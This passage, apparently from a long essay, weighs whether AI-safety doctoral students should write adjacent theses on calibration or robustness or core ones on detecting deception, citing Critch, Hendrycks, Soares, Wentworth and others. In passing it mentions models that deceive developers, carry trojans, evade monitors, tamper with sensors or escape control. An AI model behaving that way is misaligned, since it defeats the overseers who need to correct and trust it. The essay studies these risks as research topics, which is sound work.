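A student who worries about catastrophic risk may discover that she is bad at core work, or decide after a few years that the risk is small. The insurance argument holds only if one of these outcomes is reasonably likely and an adjacent thesis would then be worth noticeably more to her than a core one. It is the only career-capital argument under which the choice is a hedge in the strict sense.

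Gleave wrote that people very commonly switch topics once they know the field better, and recommended universities whose professors cover the whole range of AI research. Bhalgat, in *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, argues that a student's core skills keep other opportunities open to her even if her topic loses relevance. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written for people hoping to start in autumn 2025, treats the degree itself as an option, because applying is a relatively small commitment and a student who starts can leave if something better turns up.

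According to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, some students who should quit their PhD stay because quitting feels like failure. The writer did quit, and it helped that they had planned to reassess the PhD later, before they started it.

Most of this flexibility comes from the degree and the department, so a student gets it with a core thesis too. How much extra protection an adjacent topic gives her depends on which core topic she gives up. It may be small for Hanna, whose work on deception would use ordinary interpretability techniques, but it would be greater for a student considering a highly theoretical thesis on how idealised agents reason, since fewer employers want that expertise.

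Another weakness of this insurance is that several years of calibration research wouldn't tell Hanna whether she was good at studying deception. A summer project on deception would tell her more. Gleave's advice partly addresses this, because he strongly encouraged doctoral students to work on beneficial AI at least part-time.

An adjacent thesis could help a student who has no savings, or whose visa depends on her position. She might otherwise give up on safety entirely, and the thesis would at least keep her close enough to try later. *Should you do a PhD?* instead advises anyone who wants to do research to do the research they want to do, at a company or think tank if it mainly happens there. This is good advice for someone who could recover from a failed project.

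### Faster feedback

The remaining argument for starting in an adjacent field is that people learn research by trying many ideas and seeing how they turn out, and agreed tasks and measures let them see this sooner. Hanna could test many calibration ideas in the time one idea about deception would take. If the deception idea failed, she might not know whether the idea was bad or her deceptive models were unrealistic.

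Gleave and colleagues think that working without a mentor may set an independent researcher back only a little in a field like interpretability, where experiments produce results quickly, and much more in fields where they don't. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo similarly advises people without a mentor to choose research with fast feedback.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that slow feedback is a reason not to do a PhD on any topic. Projects last for months or years, and a student may meet her supervisor only once a week. She learns whether a project succeeded only long after finishing it. People at a company or non-profit typically hear from their manager more often. But this objection applies mostly to finished projects. Hanna would wait just as long for a conference's decision on either topic, but she would learn much sooner from a benchmark whether a calibration method worked.

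A more serious objection is that Hanna would get fast feedback on whether her methods work but not on her research taste, which *What's the causal effect of a PhD?* defines as the ability to work out which problem to tackle next and explain why. She could learn from a lower calibration error that a method worked, but not whether anyone needed it. The writer was in graduate school largely to acquire research taste by seeing hundreds of good research decisions, and thought that success depended entirely on the adviser's taste and availability. In a reply, the safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the adviser was the only route.

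### Learning what matters for safety

Gleave and colleagues concede the point. They think a PhD trains students very well to predict how a project will turn out, but not to judge whether the outcome matters for safety, unless other students or academics in the department care about alignment. They also think many students waste their freedom on low-risk, incremental work. This is awkward for an argument about training research leads, because a lead who can't tell which results matter may direct a whole team towards the wrong ones.

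Gleave and colleagues suggest remedies that mostly lie outside the degree. The student can go to safety conferences and workshops, work for a time at a safety hub in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, or intern at a safety non-profit or on a company's safety team. If a few people in her department are interested, they can start a reading group. One member studies another safety researcher's agenda in depth and defends it while the rest challenge it, which Gleave and colleagues note feels less personal than criticising the agenda of someone in the room. They also like low-stakes meetings where people bring half-formed ideas, since it's discouraging to work hard on an idea and then see it rejected.

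The student should also write one- or two-page proposals for her best ideas and show them to safety researchers and other AI researchers. Safety researchers can tell her whether success would make any difference to the risk, and other AI researchers can tell her whether the project is feasible and technically interesting. An ordinary department won't require any of this, and most of it is easier for someone who lives near one of the hubs, but a two-page proposal takes little time. Hanna could write one on detecting deception while still working on her first calibration paper, and find out whether safety researchers thought the project was worth doing before she had to decide about her third year.

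## The case that adjacent topics are already safety work

Some researchers think that a student who chooses robustness or interpretability compromises nothing, because progress in these fields makes a catastrophe less likely whether or not she later changes topic. They see such work as a contribution in itself, whereas Critch's early advice was to treat it only as training. A student who shares their view isn't hedging when she chooses one of these topics.

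She does need a theory of impact, an account of the steps by which her research is supposed to reduce the risk. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (existential risk), a 2022 forum post by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, sets out these steps for about a dozen research areas. They give several arguments for each area, along with criticisms they have heard, and warn that no single argument is decisive. Hendrycks had worked on some of these areas, so he was partly rating his own field.

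### How each field could reduce the risk

The argument for counting adversarial robustness as safety work is that developers are likely to train future systems using two networks, one that scores how well an outcome matches human values and another that learns to get high scores. Training will push the second network towards anything the first scores highly by mistake, much as an attacker looks for a small change to a picture of a cat that makes a classifier label it a toaster. If such mistakes are hard enough to find, the easiest way for the second network to score well is to do what the developers wanted. Systems that monitor for destructive behaviour need the same protection, because a capable model might look for ways to evade them.

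Hendrycks and co-authors also defend the field's habit of working on images. An attacker with access to an image model can calculate how to change each pixel to increase the model's error, whereas attacks on text were weaker at the time. They wanted researchers to practise against the strongest attacks, since more capable models would presumably find stronger ones. But they acknowledge that little knowledge seemed to transfer between images and text, and that existing defences made models noticeably less accurate on ordinary inputs.

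A defence against tiny changes in colour, as in the cat example, may do nothing to stop a model from finding an entirely unfamiliar way to get a high score from the scoring network. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) accordingly encourages work on attacks that people can see or that the defender doesn't know about in advance. The argument therefore supports this kind of robustness research much more than the rest, but this kind lacks the agreed attacks that make robustness easy to publish in. According to the post, academics also rarely study the robustness of larger systems because they lack the computing power.

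Anomaly detection means noticing inputs or behaviour unlike anything in the training data, so that a system can alert a person or fall back on a cautious action. It could expose a model that games its reward, or a misaligned system that is already causing harm on a small scale. One criticism in the post is that an alarm is useless if the rogue model is already unstoppable when it goes off. Another difficulty is that a detector learns what is normal from examples, so if a model had been deceiving its users all along, its deception would count as normal.

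Hendrycks and co-authors argue for calibration by comparing a model's confidence to the dials in a chemical plant. Operators who can't trust the dials learn to ignore them, and then miss the warning before an accident. They also want a network that scores outcomes by human values to report uncertainty where moral theories disagree, so that another system doesn't pursue a doubtful ideal to an extreme. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither helps much when a model's statements contradict what it internally represents as true. The post treats detecting that mismatch as part of a separate area, honesty.

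Interpretability, which the post calls transparency, has the most direct connection to the core problems. Good tools would let people predict what a model will do in untested situations, and might expose deception before the model acts on it. Yet Hendrycks and co-authors considered it the least tractable of the four. They repeat the complaint that tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the US military's research agency, had produced no solid results. Researchers had also failed at goals they set themselves, such as finding a function that someone else had hidden in a network. Hendrycks and co-authors wrote this before the rapid growth in safety papers from 2023.

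They rate every area from one to three dots. The table shows the ratings for the areas above and for trojans, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a model's input contains a particular trigger.

| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Calibration | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 3 | 1 | 1 |
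| Trojans | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Honesty | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Honesty is rated above calibration on importance and neglectedness, and equal to it on tractability. On these ratings alone, someone who accepts this defence of adjacent topics should still tell Hanna to write about deception, but the ratings don't account for what her adviser can supervise. Trojans may be a good compromise for some students. The post recommends them partly because they are a standard machine-learning problem on which safety researchers could gain career capital, though it concedes that planted behaviour may be hidden quite differently from behaviour a model develops by itself.

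### Writing for academics

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, published a year earlier, covers many of the same areas but contains little explicit discussion of existential risk. According to the later post, the paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of the subject.

In the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues refer to "long-term and long-tail risks", where long-tail risks are rare events that may be very severe. They illustrate robustness with stop signs printed on shirts and with the automated trading that briefly wiped a trillion dollars off the stock market in 2010. They express the core worry in milder language, writing that advanced systems may come to deceive people "not out of malice" but because deception helps them win human approval. They also include the argument about one network exploiting the errors of another. A reader could agree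 with all of this and take up the research without an opinion about extinction.

Hendrycks gave a further reason for writing this way in a comment for the *Alignment Newsletter*. He thought the problems needed thousands of researchers and wanted more than a third of the machine-learning community to work on safety. To achieve this, he needed to offer problems that would gradually build support beyond the small group of people who already worried about catastrophe.

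This is a sensible way to recruit researchers, but someone who joined because of stop signs has no particular reason to prefer studying unfamiliar attacks to scoring slightly better on familiar ones. Reviewers also won't examine how the research is supposed to reduce the risk. If Hanna justifies her calibration thesis by its use in medical diagnosis, they will check whether it helps with diagnosis, and she will have to ask somebody else whether it makes a catastrophe less likely.

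Hanna may have less need to be discreet than the paper's authors did. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. So a reviewer might well sympathise with Hanna's worries but still need a paragraph explaining them.

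### Critch's scores

By 2020, Critch saw adjacent research as more than training. After spending two years on the ARCHES report, he used what he had learned to score each of ten existing research areas out of ten. He calls the scores "entirely subjective" and says he made them with essentially no deference to other researchers.

Helpfulness is how much contributions to an area are likely to reduce existential risk, given that anyone can use the results, including people who will misuse them. Educational value is how much a researcher who cares about that risk would gain from studying the area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks is needed, so a fashionable area can still be neglected.

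| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Out-of-distribution robustness is about whether a system keeps working when its surroundings differ from its training data, with or without an attacker. It overlaps with adversarial robustness but isn't the same field, so Critch's score of 1 doesn't directly contradict Hendrycks. Critch gives it a low score because he expects companies to use the results mainly to release products sooner, and thinks its researchers seldom reflect on society.

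Critch gives interpretability a score of 8, for reasons that only partly concern deception. He expects it to stop developers from misjudging their own systems and to make developers easier to hold to account. He thinks its most important use may be between institutions. For example, two countries that rely heavily on AI might find it easier to agree on a treaty if each could see what the other's systems were doing.

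Agent foundations scores only 3 for helpfulness because a better theory of how agents decide could equally help advertisers manipulate people. It scores 8 for education, the highest in the list, because he thinks it is the best area for exposing faulty assumptions. As an example of the thinking he has in mind, he supposes that AI systems do something risky a million times, such as making a decision with important consequences for society. If each instance is safe with probability $q$, independently of the others, all of them are safe with probability $q^{1{,}000{,}000}$. For that to reach even 55%, $q$ must be about 99.99994%.

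The scores also depend on Critch's unusual view of where the danger lies. He gives preference learning (teaching systems what people want) 1 out of 10, and considers alignment research in general unhelpful for the same reason he considers robustness research unhelpful. He worries less about a single system that disobeys its user than about many obedient systems whose combined effects nobody controls. A student who thinks deception is the main danger can't simply adopt his 6 for fairness, because he based it on a different concern.

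### From research to regulation

The high score for fairness depends on what Critch calls governance demands, which are social and political pressures for AI to have some property, such as being fair or not causing extinction. He thinks the most important thing a computer scientist can do about existential risk is to prepare for such demands.

In his account, researchers anticipate a demand and publish methods that partly meet it, which makes it harder for companies to claim that the demand is impossible. That claim may hold up when the methods are ten years away, but it sounds like an excuse when they already exist, especially once one company uses them. Lawmakers can usually pass a rule only if it looks achievable, so the research makes the rule politically possible. The rule then gives every company a reason to use the methods and improve them. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly make a similar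 point, writing that regulators can set higher standards when researchers have ready-made solutions.

Critch adds that researchers mustn't exaggerate how complete their solutions are. Otherwise people stop believing claims that a demand is achievable, and the whole process depends on that belief.

The bank with the loan-approval model is a good test of Critch's account. The public wants the bank to treat groups fairly, and the bank replies that a fair model would be useless for predicting who repays. Suppose researchers show that the bank can equalise approval rates among people who would repay, with a small loss of accuracy. A regulator could reasonably require this, and a bank that complied would embarrass the others, so Critch's account works well up to this point.

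But some measures of fairness conflict, and Critch includes research on these conflicts among the fairness papers he values most. A regulator who demanded that the bank satisfy every measure would be asking for the impossible, and the bank's lawyers could cite a theorem to prove it. The same theorem would help a regulator who was willing to choose one measure and defend that choice.

It is harder to connect fair loans to a lower risk of extinction. Critch hopes that fairness research will make computer scientists more aware of society and make the field easier to govern. He also hopes it will draw attention to how unfair it is to endanger all of humanity without giving everyone a say. These effects are plausible but indirect. A bank that equalises its approval rates shows that companies can obey rules about AI, but someone else would still have to develop methods for regulators to tell whether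 a model is deceptive.

Critch thinks it is important to get regulation started. He praises the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, because legislators can now amend it without first arguing about whether to regulate companies' use of data at all. If fairness rules work the same way, they might make later rules on dangerous AI easier to pass. But Critch was forecasting the next 10 to 30 years, and one more thesis would add little to the calls for fairness rules, which were already popular in 2020.

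Daniel Filan objected, in the comments on Critch's post, that many governance demands are unjust or do little for existential safety. Established companies, for example, can capture a regulator and get rules that mainly hurt their competitors. Filan wanted researchers to help only with legitimate demands. Critch agreed, but defended fairness as a useful demand because people fight less when things are fairer. The field had not yet settled on the best definition of fairness, but he cared more that technical researchers were thinking about it at all.

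Rohin Shah's objection to the scores may be more serious. He argued that most demands will ask for some loosely described property, such as fairness. Developers would have to work out which behaviour counts, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it keeps doing so in every situation. The last step is out-of-distribution robustness. Shah expected this approach to work within a decade for a rule that chatbots should almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. If he is right, Critch's own mechanism implies that robustness should score much higher than 1 out of 10 for helpfulness. Another commenter, Nisan, made the same case for alignment, arguing that better techniques could support a rule against products that do things nobody wants.

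The mechanism is believable, but it supports almost any topic that might one day help a company comply with a rule. It doesn't by itself explain why fairness should score 6 and robustness 1. To explain that difference, Critch also needs his claim that robustness research mostly leads to earlier deployment.

### Does robustness research only speed up deployment?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training systems on human preferences, questioned this claim. He thought Critch was assuming that companies release a system as soon as its reliability reaches some fixed level. In that case, better robustness research would lead to an earlier release without making the released system more reliable.

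Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. They might release a system when its reliability and speed add up to a certain total. Extra reliability would then let them release a slower but more reliable system to the public.

Whether robustness research makes a released system safer can depend on how the company decides when to release it. Suppose a system's reliability and speed both start at zero and rise by one point a year. A company that waits for a reliability of 5 releases in year five. A company that waits for a combined total of 10 also releases in year five, with reliability at 5. Now suppose that robustness research adds two points of reliability from the start. The first company releases two years earlier, with reliability still at 5. The second releases a year earlier, with reliability at 6.

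Critch replied that Christiano had more or less understood him correctly. He thought reliability mattered so much in deciding whether to deploy real technology that treating it as the only factor was roughly right. His claim was that robustness research had little direct value for humanity's long-term fate, not that people should be afraid of it. He still thought it was worth learning about and called its educational value "high", though he had scored it only a 4.

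The disagreement is partly about how companies behave, and neither of them offered evidence on that. It also matters which kind of reliability a company waits for. If a model often gets invoices wrong, customers will notice, so the company has to fix this before release. Research on invoice errors may therefore just bring the release forward, as Critch says. Customers won't notice a failure that has never happened, such as a model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape control. The company isn't waiting for a fix to that, so research on it is less likely to speed up the release. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise observe that companies have incentives to make systems partly robust, but not usually to prepare for events outside past experience.

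Christiano also pressed Critch on his question of how anyone could know that an operation that had been safe a thousand times in a controlled setting would be safe a million times in changing conditions. Christiano pointed out that robustness researchers are basically trying to find this out. He thought that many people, unlike Critch, expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as bad during training. If those people are right, making good behaviour last after training is a large part of the problem. Critch didn't answer this point in his reply.

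Hendrycks and co-authors try to address a related danger by choosing research that doesn't make models more capable. Many calibration methods, for example, adjust a trained model's confidence without changing its accuracy. Choosing such research doesn't fully answer Critch's objection, because a hospital might buy a diagnostic model once its confidence scores were trustworthy, even if its diagnoses were no better than before.

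### Choosing among adjacent topics

In Critch's table, the helpfulness scores of three fields that a cautious student might consider range from 1 to 8. A general defense of "adjacent topics" therefore covers both work he thinks is very valuable and work he thinks is nearly worthless. He gives very different scores to robustness and fairness, the two topics San Joaquin preferred to interpretability.

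The topic that teaches students the most may be a poor one to contribute to. Critch ranks agent foundations first for education but gives it only 3 for helpfulness. He gives accountability research, which is about holding people responsible for what their systems do, 8 for helpfulness and 3 for education, because there was still so little technical work to learn from. A student who follows his older advice and spends her first years on whatever helps her understand safety would start with theory and probably avoid robustness. If she wants her thesis itself to reduce the risk, interpretability would be a better choice.

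A student should also consider forecasts, since one who starts in 2026 may not finish until 2032. Critch expected interpretability's neglect score to fall from 6 to 2 by 2030. Recent counts show many interpretability papers, which suggests that a newcomer will have plenty of competition. The counts don't prove his forecast right, however, because he was measuring technical progress rather than the number of people working in the area.

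Critch does not score calibration separately. Several papers he recommends under out-of-distribution robustness are about a model's confidence, so Hanna's first proposal probably belongs in that category, which he scores at 1 for helpfulness and 4 for education. Her proposal on deception uses interpretability methods, which he scores at 8 for helpfulness and 6 for education. He and Hendrycks disagree about a good deal, but the deception thesis ranks higher on both their lists.

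If her adviser won't support that, she could choose a better calibration topic. Hendrycks and co-authors describe calibration against adversaries as highly neglected, although calibration overall is crowded. Hanna could study whether a language model's confidence stays accurate when another system searches for questions the model gets confidently wrong. Her adviser could supervise that, and it is much closer to the problem of one network exploiting another's mistakes.

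## The case that adjacent work dilutes the core

Critics of adjacent topics worry about dilution, in which the core safety problems suffer because people or the label "safety" go to work that does little to solve them. They make four complaints. The first is that students who are worried about AI risk spend scarce effort on something else. The second is that their research gives outsiders the impression that somebody is dealing with the risk. The third is that the need to publish steers researchers towards problems they can finish, and the fourth is that being rewarded for one kind of work for years changes what people think is important. These complaints rest on different premises, so it's possible to accept one and reject the rest.

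### Lost effort

Few people care about the core problems, and a doctoral student who does has several funded years to study them, often with more freedom than she will have later. If she spends those years on calibration, they are no longer available for core work. But this is a loss only if she would otherwise have done core work that reduced the risk more than her calibration research does.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early safety non-profit, wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that almost nobody seemed to be working on the technical challenges he considered most central. He called it "flatly false" that he was pessimistic because he thought the problem extraordinarily difficult. *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* describes it as normally hard but badly neglected. Soares expected some of the theoretical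 research that MIRI supported to need a century at its recent pace. He thought that if fifty people tried such research instead of three to six, one of them might find a way through.

The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cites an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers. In a field that small, even a few hedgers matter. The 50 hedgers among 1,000 robustness students in the earlier example would make it a sixth larger.

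The best reply is that the other 950 would never have worked on deception, so a critic who counts every robustness thesis as lost effort overstates the loss twentyfold in this example. It's also unclear how much the 50 would have achieved. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that people need roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc to make progress on the hardest problems. If he's right, most first-year students would add little to core research. But he also thinks a machine-learning doctorate doesn't provide comparable skills, so his argument doesn't support the idea that a calibration thesis is good preparation.

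People willing to work on the core problems may also be less scarce than they were. The publication Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with safety mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. If good applicants are competing for a limited number of mentors, a student who stays in calibration research may leave a place for someone else. The core problems then lose only the difference between what she and her replacement would have contributed, which could still be large if she was exceptional.

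### False reassurance

In a 2018 email, Critch responded to people who advised anyone who "really cares about AI safety" to go into capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. He said his main fear was that the newcomers would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their work was relevant to safety. Companies and departments would then fill with people who were "concerned about safety", and everyone would wrongly assume that something relevant was being done. This worried him more than the possibility that the newcomers would speed up AI a little or fail to change a company's culture.

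Critch had seen this among environmentalists. Some told themselves they were working on climate change while studying the roots of a fairly arbitrary species of tree. When he asked how their research might help, they said it seemed relevant somehow, or that X might help with Y, which might help with Z, which might help with the climate. He preferred climate scientists who had roughly estimated their own chance of discovering a bacterium that could safely remove excess carbon from the atmosphere. He didn't mind if society paid people to study tree roots, as long as everyone agreed that the money was for intellectual freedom and not for preventing climate change.

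Part of this warning has little to do with adjacent topics. Critch objected to the belief that having a good person near a dangerous technology makes it safer, partly because that belief encourages people to start competing AI projects. A student who measures calibration at a university isn't starting a competing project.

The part about pretence does carry over, and it may be a greater danger in adjacent fields. Robustness shares methods and vocabulary with the core problems, so a robustness student can convince her friends that her work is safety research by leaving out a few steps in the argument, which would be harder for someone who makes models faster. Critch said he didn't want to see the pattern repeated in AI safety or AI ethics. But robustness research may really help, in which case the reassurance is at least partly justified.

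Reassurance also does harm only if a funder, lawmaker or company believes that the research makes a catastrophe less likely, and so does less than it otherwise would. Critch gives no example of this. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a paper about the field's boundaries, suggests one way it could happen, because those boundaries affect which researchers people treat as experts and include in political discussions. A parliamentary committee interested in AI safety might invite a specialist in calibration, who could answer its questions honestly and still leave its members thinking that overconfident models were the main difficulty.

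Researchers could mislead themselves in the same way. Soares reproduces an argument by his colleague Rob Bensinger against a plan to start with modest systems, such as image classifiers that ask for guidance when they are unsure. Bensinger thought aligning these systems was as different from aligning a very capable AI as building a safe bridge is from building a safe elevator. He feared that if researchers called both tasks "alignment", they would see success with classifiers as progress on aligning very capable AI.

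Wei Dai makes a related argument in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that doesn't depend on anyone exaggerating. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow a system's release while it remains unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward, while problems that leaders don't understand remain unsolved. He concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. This is close to Critch's later claim that robustness research mostly speeds up deployment. Dai's argument depends on leaders being willing to wait, which competition might prevent.

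However, Dai's distinction doesn't match the one between core and adjacent topics. A minister can easily understand a demonstration in which a model lies to its developers, so Hanna's deception thesis might address a more legible problem than an obscure calibration failure. Even a commenter whose thinking was close to Dai's didn't worry much that progress on legible problems would give people unfounded confidence.

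A student can also avoid giving false reassurance without changing her topic, by presenting a calibration paper as a paper about calibration. Many authors in adjacent fields already write this way. They never mention catastrophic risk, so they can't reassure anyone about it. The complaint is strongest against people who relabel their work, like the academics Hobbhahn met.

### The word "safetywashing"

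Critics often call misleading claims about safety "safetywashing". Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. He modelled it on "greenwashing", which he illustrated with the oil company Chevron, which spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl expected that as alignment attracted more resources, more people would have an incentive to present themselves or their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were.

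Scholl's only example from AI was a new company that planned to train models to use every API in the world (the interfaces programs use to operate one another). The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He guessed that the project would make things less safe, though he admitted knowing only what was on the company's website. The original accusation was therefore against people who build more capable systems and advertise them as safe, and he didn't mention doctoral students or robustness. He also thought that greenwashing often did some good. In his view, hotel signs that discourage guests from having their towels washed probably help a little, and he was sure some came from people who cared.

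Scholl's post seems to be the first on LessWrong to propose the word, but people were probably already using it elsewhere. A commenter, jacquesthibs, remembered hearing it a lot while working in AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps on Slack. Scholl replied that he had searched LessWrong and Google before posting and hadn't found much.

Another commenter, MathiasKB, extended the idea to people who mislead themselves. MathiasKB had left a well-paid job to work on AI as a policy trainee in the European Parliament, and later recognised having wanted to do something that looked like contributing to safety. Most of the people MathiasKB had spoken to in AI policy seemed to be making similar mistakes. They defended their work by its indirect benefits, such as gaining skills or building the field, which supporters of adjacent theses also emphasise. One of Hendrycks's employees replied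 that indirect effects are often very large and that people were too quick to distrust them.

In the same discussion, Hendrycks offered a remedy, a questionnaire called the X-Risk Sheet that he and his colleagues had designed. It requires authors who claim that a paper reduces existential risk to explain how. One reader compared it to the safety forms that psychology students rush through before a deadline, and expected it to make researchers with nothing to say about safety discuss it anyway. Hendrycks's employee replied that critics would at least have a specific written claim to attack, whereas in conversation researchers can change their explanation to suit the listener. The employee wanted the sheets only for papers that claim to be about safety or seek safety funding, which would exempt most fairness and calibration papers.

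The term "safetywashing" has since become broader. *Beware safety washing* (2023) included people who talk about safety when they mean that an AI is unbiased and not hateful. A commenter objected that making a system harmless now is relevant to making it harmless later, and added that anyone can check a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to safety, so it's hard to show that a company is doing it wrong. A 2024 paper, also called *Safetywashing*, applied the term to benchmarks that largely track general capability. *Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper on the ICML conference website, uses it to mean that current evaluations systematically overestimate how safe language models are. An accusation of safetywashing may therefore mean that someone is dishonest, or only that a test is poor.

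### The selection of easy problems

Researchers also have reasons to avoid the hardest problems, even if they describe their work honestly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, made this point harshly in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thought the field's main problems were out of reach, so the field had selected for people who would work in it anyway. Almost all of them, he wrote, were there for problems on which "they can appear to succeed and publish a paper claiming success". He also thought the field couldn't recognise real progress, so a billion dollars in funding would produce mostly noise.

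Soares expects that an AI system will at some point quickly become capable in many new areas, and that its good behaviour won't carry over as well as its abilities. He wrote that most newcomers pursued research whose stated goals had little to do with what he saw as the difficult parts of the problem. Some studied a local feature of current models and called it alignment, which he thought watered down the term. He endorsed interpretability as an exception. He also stressed that he considered the people he criticised virtuous, and that someone who works on a different problem is no more to blame than someone who never tries.

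In his essay, Wentworth uses two imagined new researchers to show how this could happen without anyone behaving badly. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, comes to understand why this is hard, correctly decides that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with one another to help a person judge their answers. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep supporting him. It is much easier to see that Bob has produced something than to measure whether his work helps humanity survive.

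Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between hard and easy problems. Each year, 80% of those on easy problems and 20% of those on hard ones get a result they can show, and the rest leave. After two years, 32 people remain on easy problems and 2 on hard ones. Although the newcomers were equally interested in both, 94% of those who remain work on easy problems, and the next student could naturally conclude that the field is about those problems.

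Yudkowsky, Soares and Wentworth were criticising people who already called themselves safety researchers. The pressure they described is presumably stronger in robustness or calibration, where results come sooner and reviewers know how to score them. Yudkowsky was also sceptical of people with impressive records in fields with fast feedback. He thought they might not do equally good work without it, and that some had chosen their field because success there would be easy to see. This directly challenges the idea that students should first learn research where feedback is fast.

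These critics, though, might find a thesis on a core topic like deception almost as disappointing as one on calibration. Bob's topic is a form of scalable oversight, one of the core problems, but Wentworth still says Bob has made no progress on any likely bottleneck. Hanna's deception detector would meet a similar objection. Yudkowsky warns that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

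One reply is that researchers often solve hard problems by first solving easier ones. *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that publishing papers forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems. Its author accepted in the comments that academics would sometimes chase the wrong measure, but preferred that to being unable to measure much progress. Another commenter doubted that anyone could usefully simplify a problem that nobody yet understands. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. He also assumes that most of the field is avoiding the important problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments.

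The critics also disagree about what would help. Soares praised Wentworth for attacking the real problem with his research on concepts that very different minds might share, but didn't believe its main hypothesis. Soares wanted more interpretability research, whereas Hendrycks has called the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (explaining a network by its internal workings) "misguided", according to Transformer. Wentworth writes in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that alignment researchers lack even the right frames for thinking about the field's problems. These disagreements make it hard to tell a student which topic wouldn't dilute the core. They don't mean every topic is equally good, since people can agree that a plan misses the problem without agreeing on a better one.

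Critics also haven't shown that people make faster progress outside universities. One commenter in the debate about academia argued that they do, because Chris Olah's teams at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced a disproportionate share of the advances in mechanistic interpretability. Another replied that academics had developed SHAP and LIME, two well-known methods for explaining a model's predictions. These examples are weak evidence about the average student, who can't choose between an ordinary department and a place on Olah's team. Soares himself estimated that some of MIRI's research would take a century, which makes it hard to present independent work as the quick alternative. And if Yudkowsky is right that the field can't recognise real progress, it would be very difficult to compare places by how much progress they make.

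### Drift

Professional rewards may also change a researcher's judgment. After years of pleasing calibration reviewers, Hanna could come to overrate the topic without learning anything that justifies the change. Her thesis would then fail as a hedge, because she would no longer switch to core problems even if guaranteed a job working on them.

Wentworth describes something similar that can start within seconds. Another of his imaginary researchers, Carol, discovers that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. She briefly wonders how to manage without accurate sensors, has no idea where to begin, and returns to an easier problem. She finds a justification only afterwards, perhaps that the easier problem will bring useful marginal progress. He thinks that most often she doesn't need one, because the people around her act as if her work is useful. If somebody refutes one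 justification, she will quickly find another.

This is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test. An argument for studying calibration could be sound or a rationalisation, and a critic who assumes it is a rationalisation can dismiss anything Carol says. Hanna might also change her mind for good reasons, such as finding that overconfident models mislead their overseers more often than deceptive ones. She could protect herself a little by writing down in her first year what evidence would persuade her that calibration matters more, and asking someone outside her field to hold her to it.

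People who work on core problems can drift too. According to a paper quoted in Transformer, researchers worried about AI may over-interpret signs of scheming, partly because they belong to a small community with similar expectations. The paper compares their situation to research on ape language, which went wrong some 50 years ago. A student who joined a deception group to escape the priorities of calibration reviewers would still work among people who reward certain conclusions.

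Incentives sometimes draw people towards safety as well. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, whom Transformer also quotes, say the demand for advisers has pushed some academics in language processing into mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

### What is good for the student and what is good for the field

Drift happens to individuals, though the field suffers if many of the people who meant to come back never do. The other three complaints are mainly about the field. One student's calibration thesis has almost no effect on what lawmakers believe, and Bob is sensible to continue with a project that is going well, but the field has a problem when most people do the same.

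The conflict is clearest for research that will probably fail. Soares wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing about a hundred fairly unrelated plans, he would start to think the odds were favourable, even if he expected each plan to fail. Suppose each plan has a 3% chance of solving an important problem, independently of the others. With five attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14%, and with a hundred it is 95%. The field should want a hundred attempts, but each student who makes one has a 97% chance of failing, so every student who needs a job afterwards has good reason to hedge.

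Telling students to be braver would put all of this risk on them. A funder could instead judge them by how well they investigated a difficult idea, so that Alice could report why she got nowhere and still find her next job. Yudkowsky had more hope in promising large payments for good work after somebody has done it. But that would do nothing for the ninety-seven or so who failed, and a student without savings couldn't afford to try. Wentworth would recruit people who already see a way into the hard problems, and let them form a community mostly separate from the current field. This might stop them from drifting towards easier work, but they would get less criticism from outsiders.

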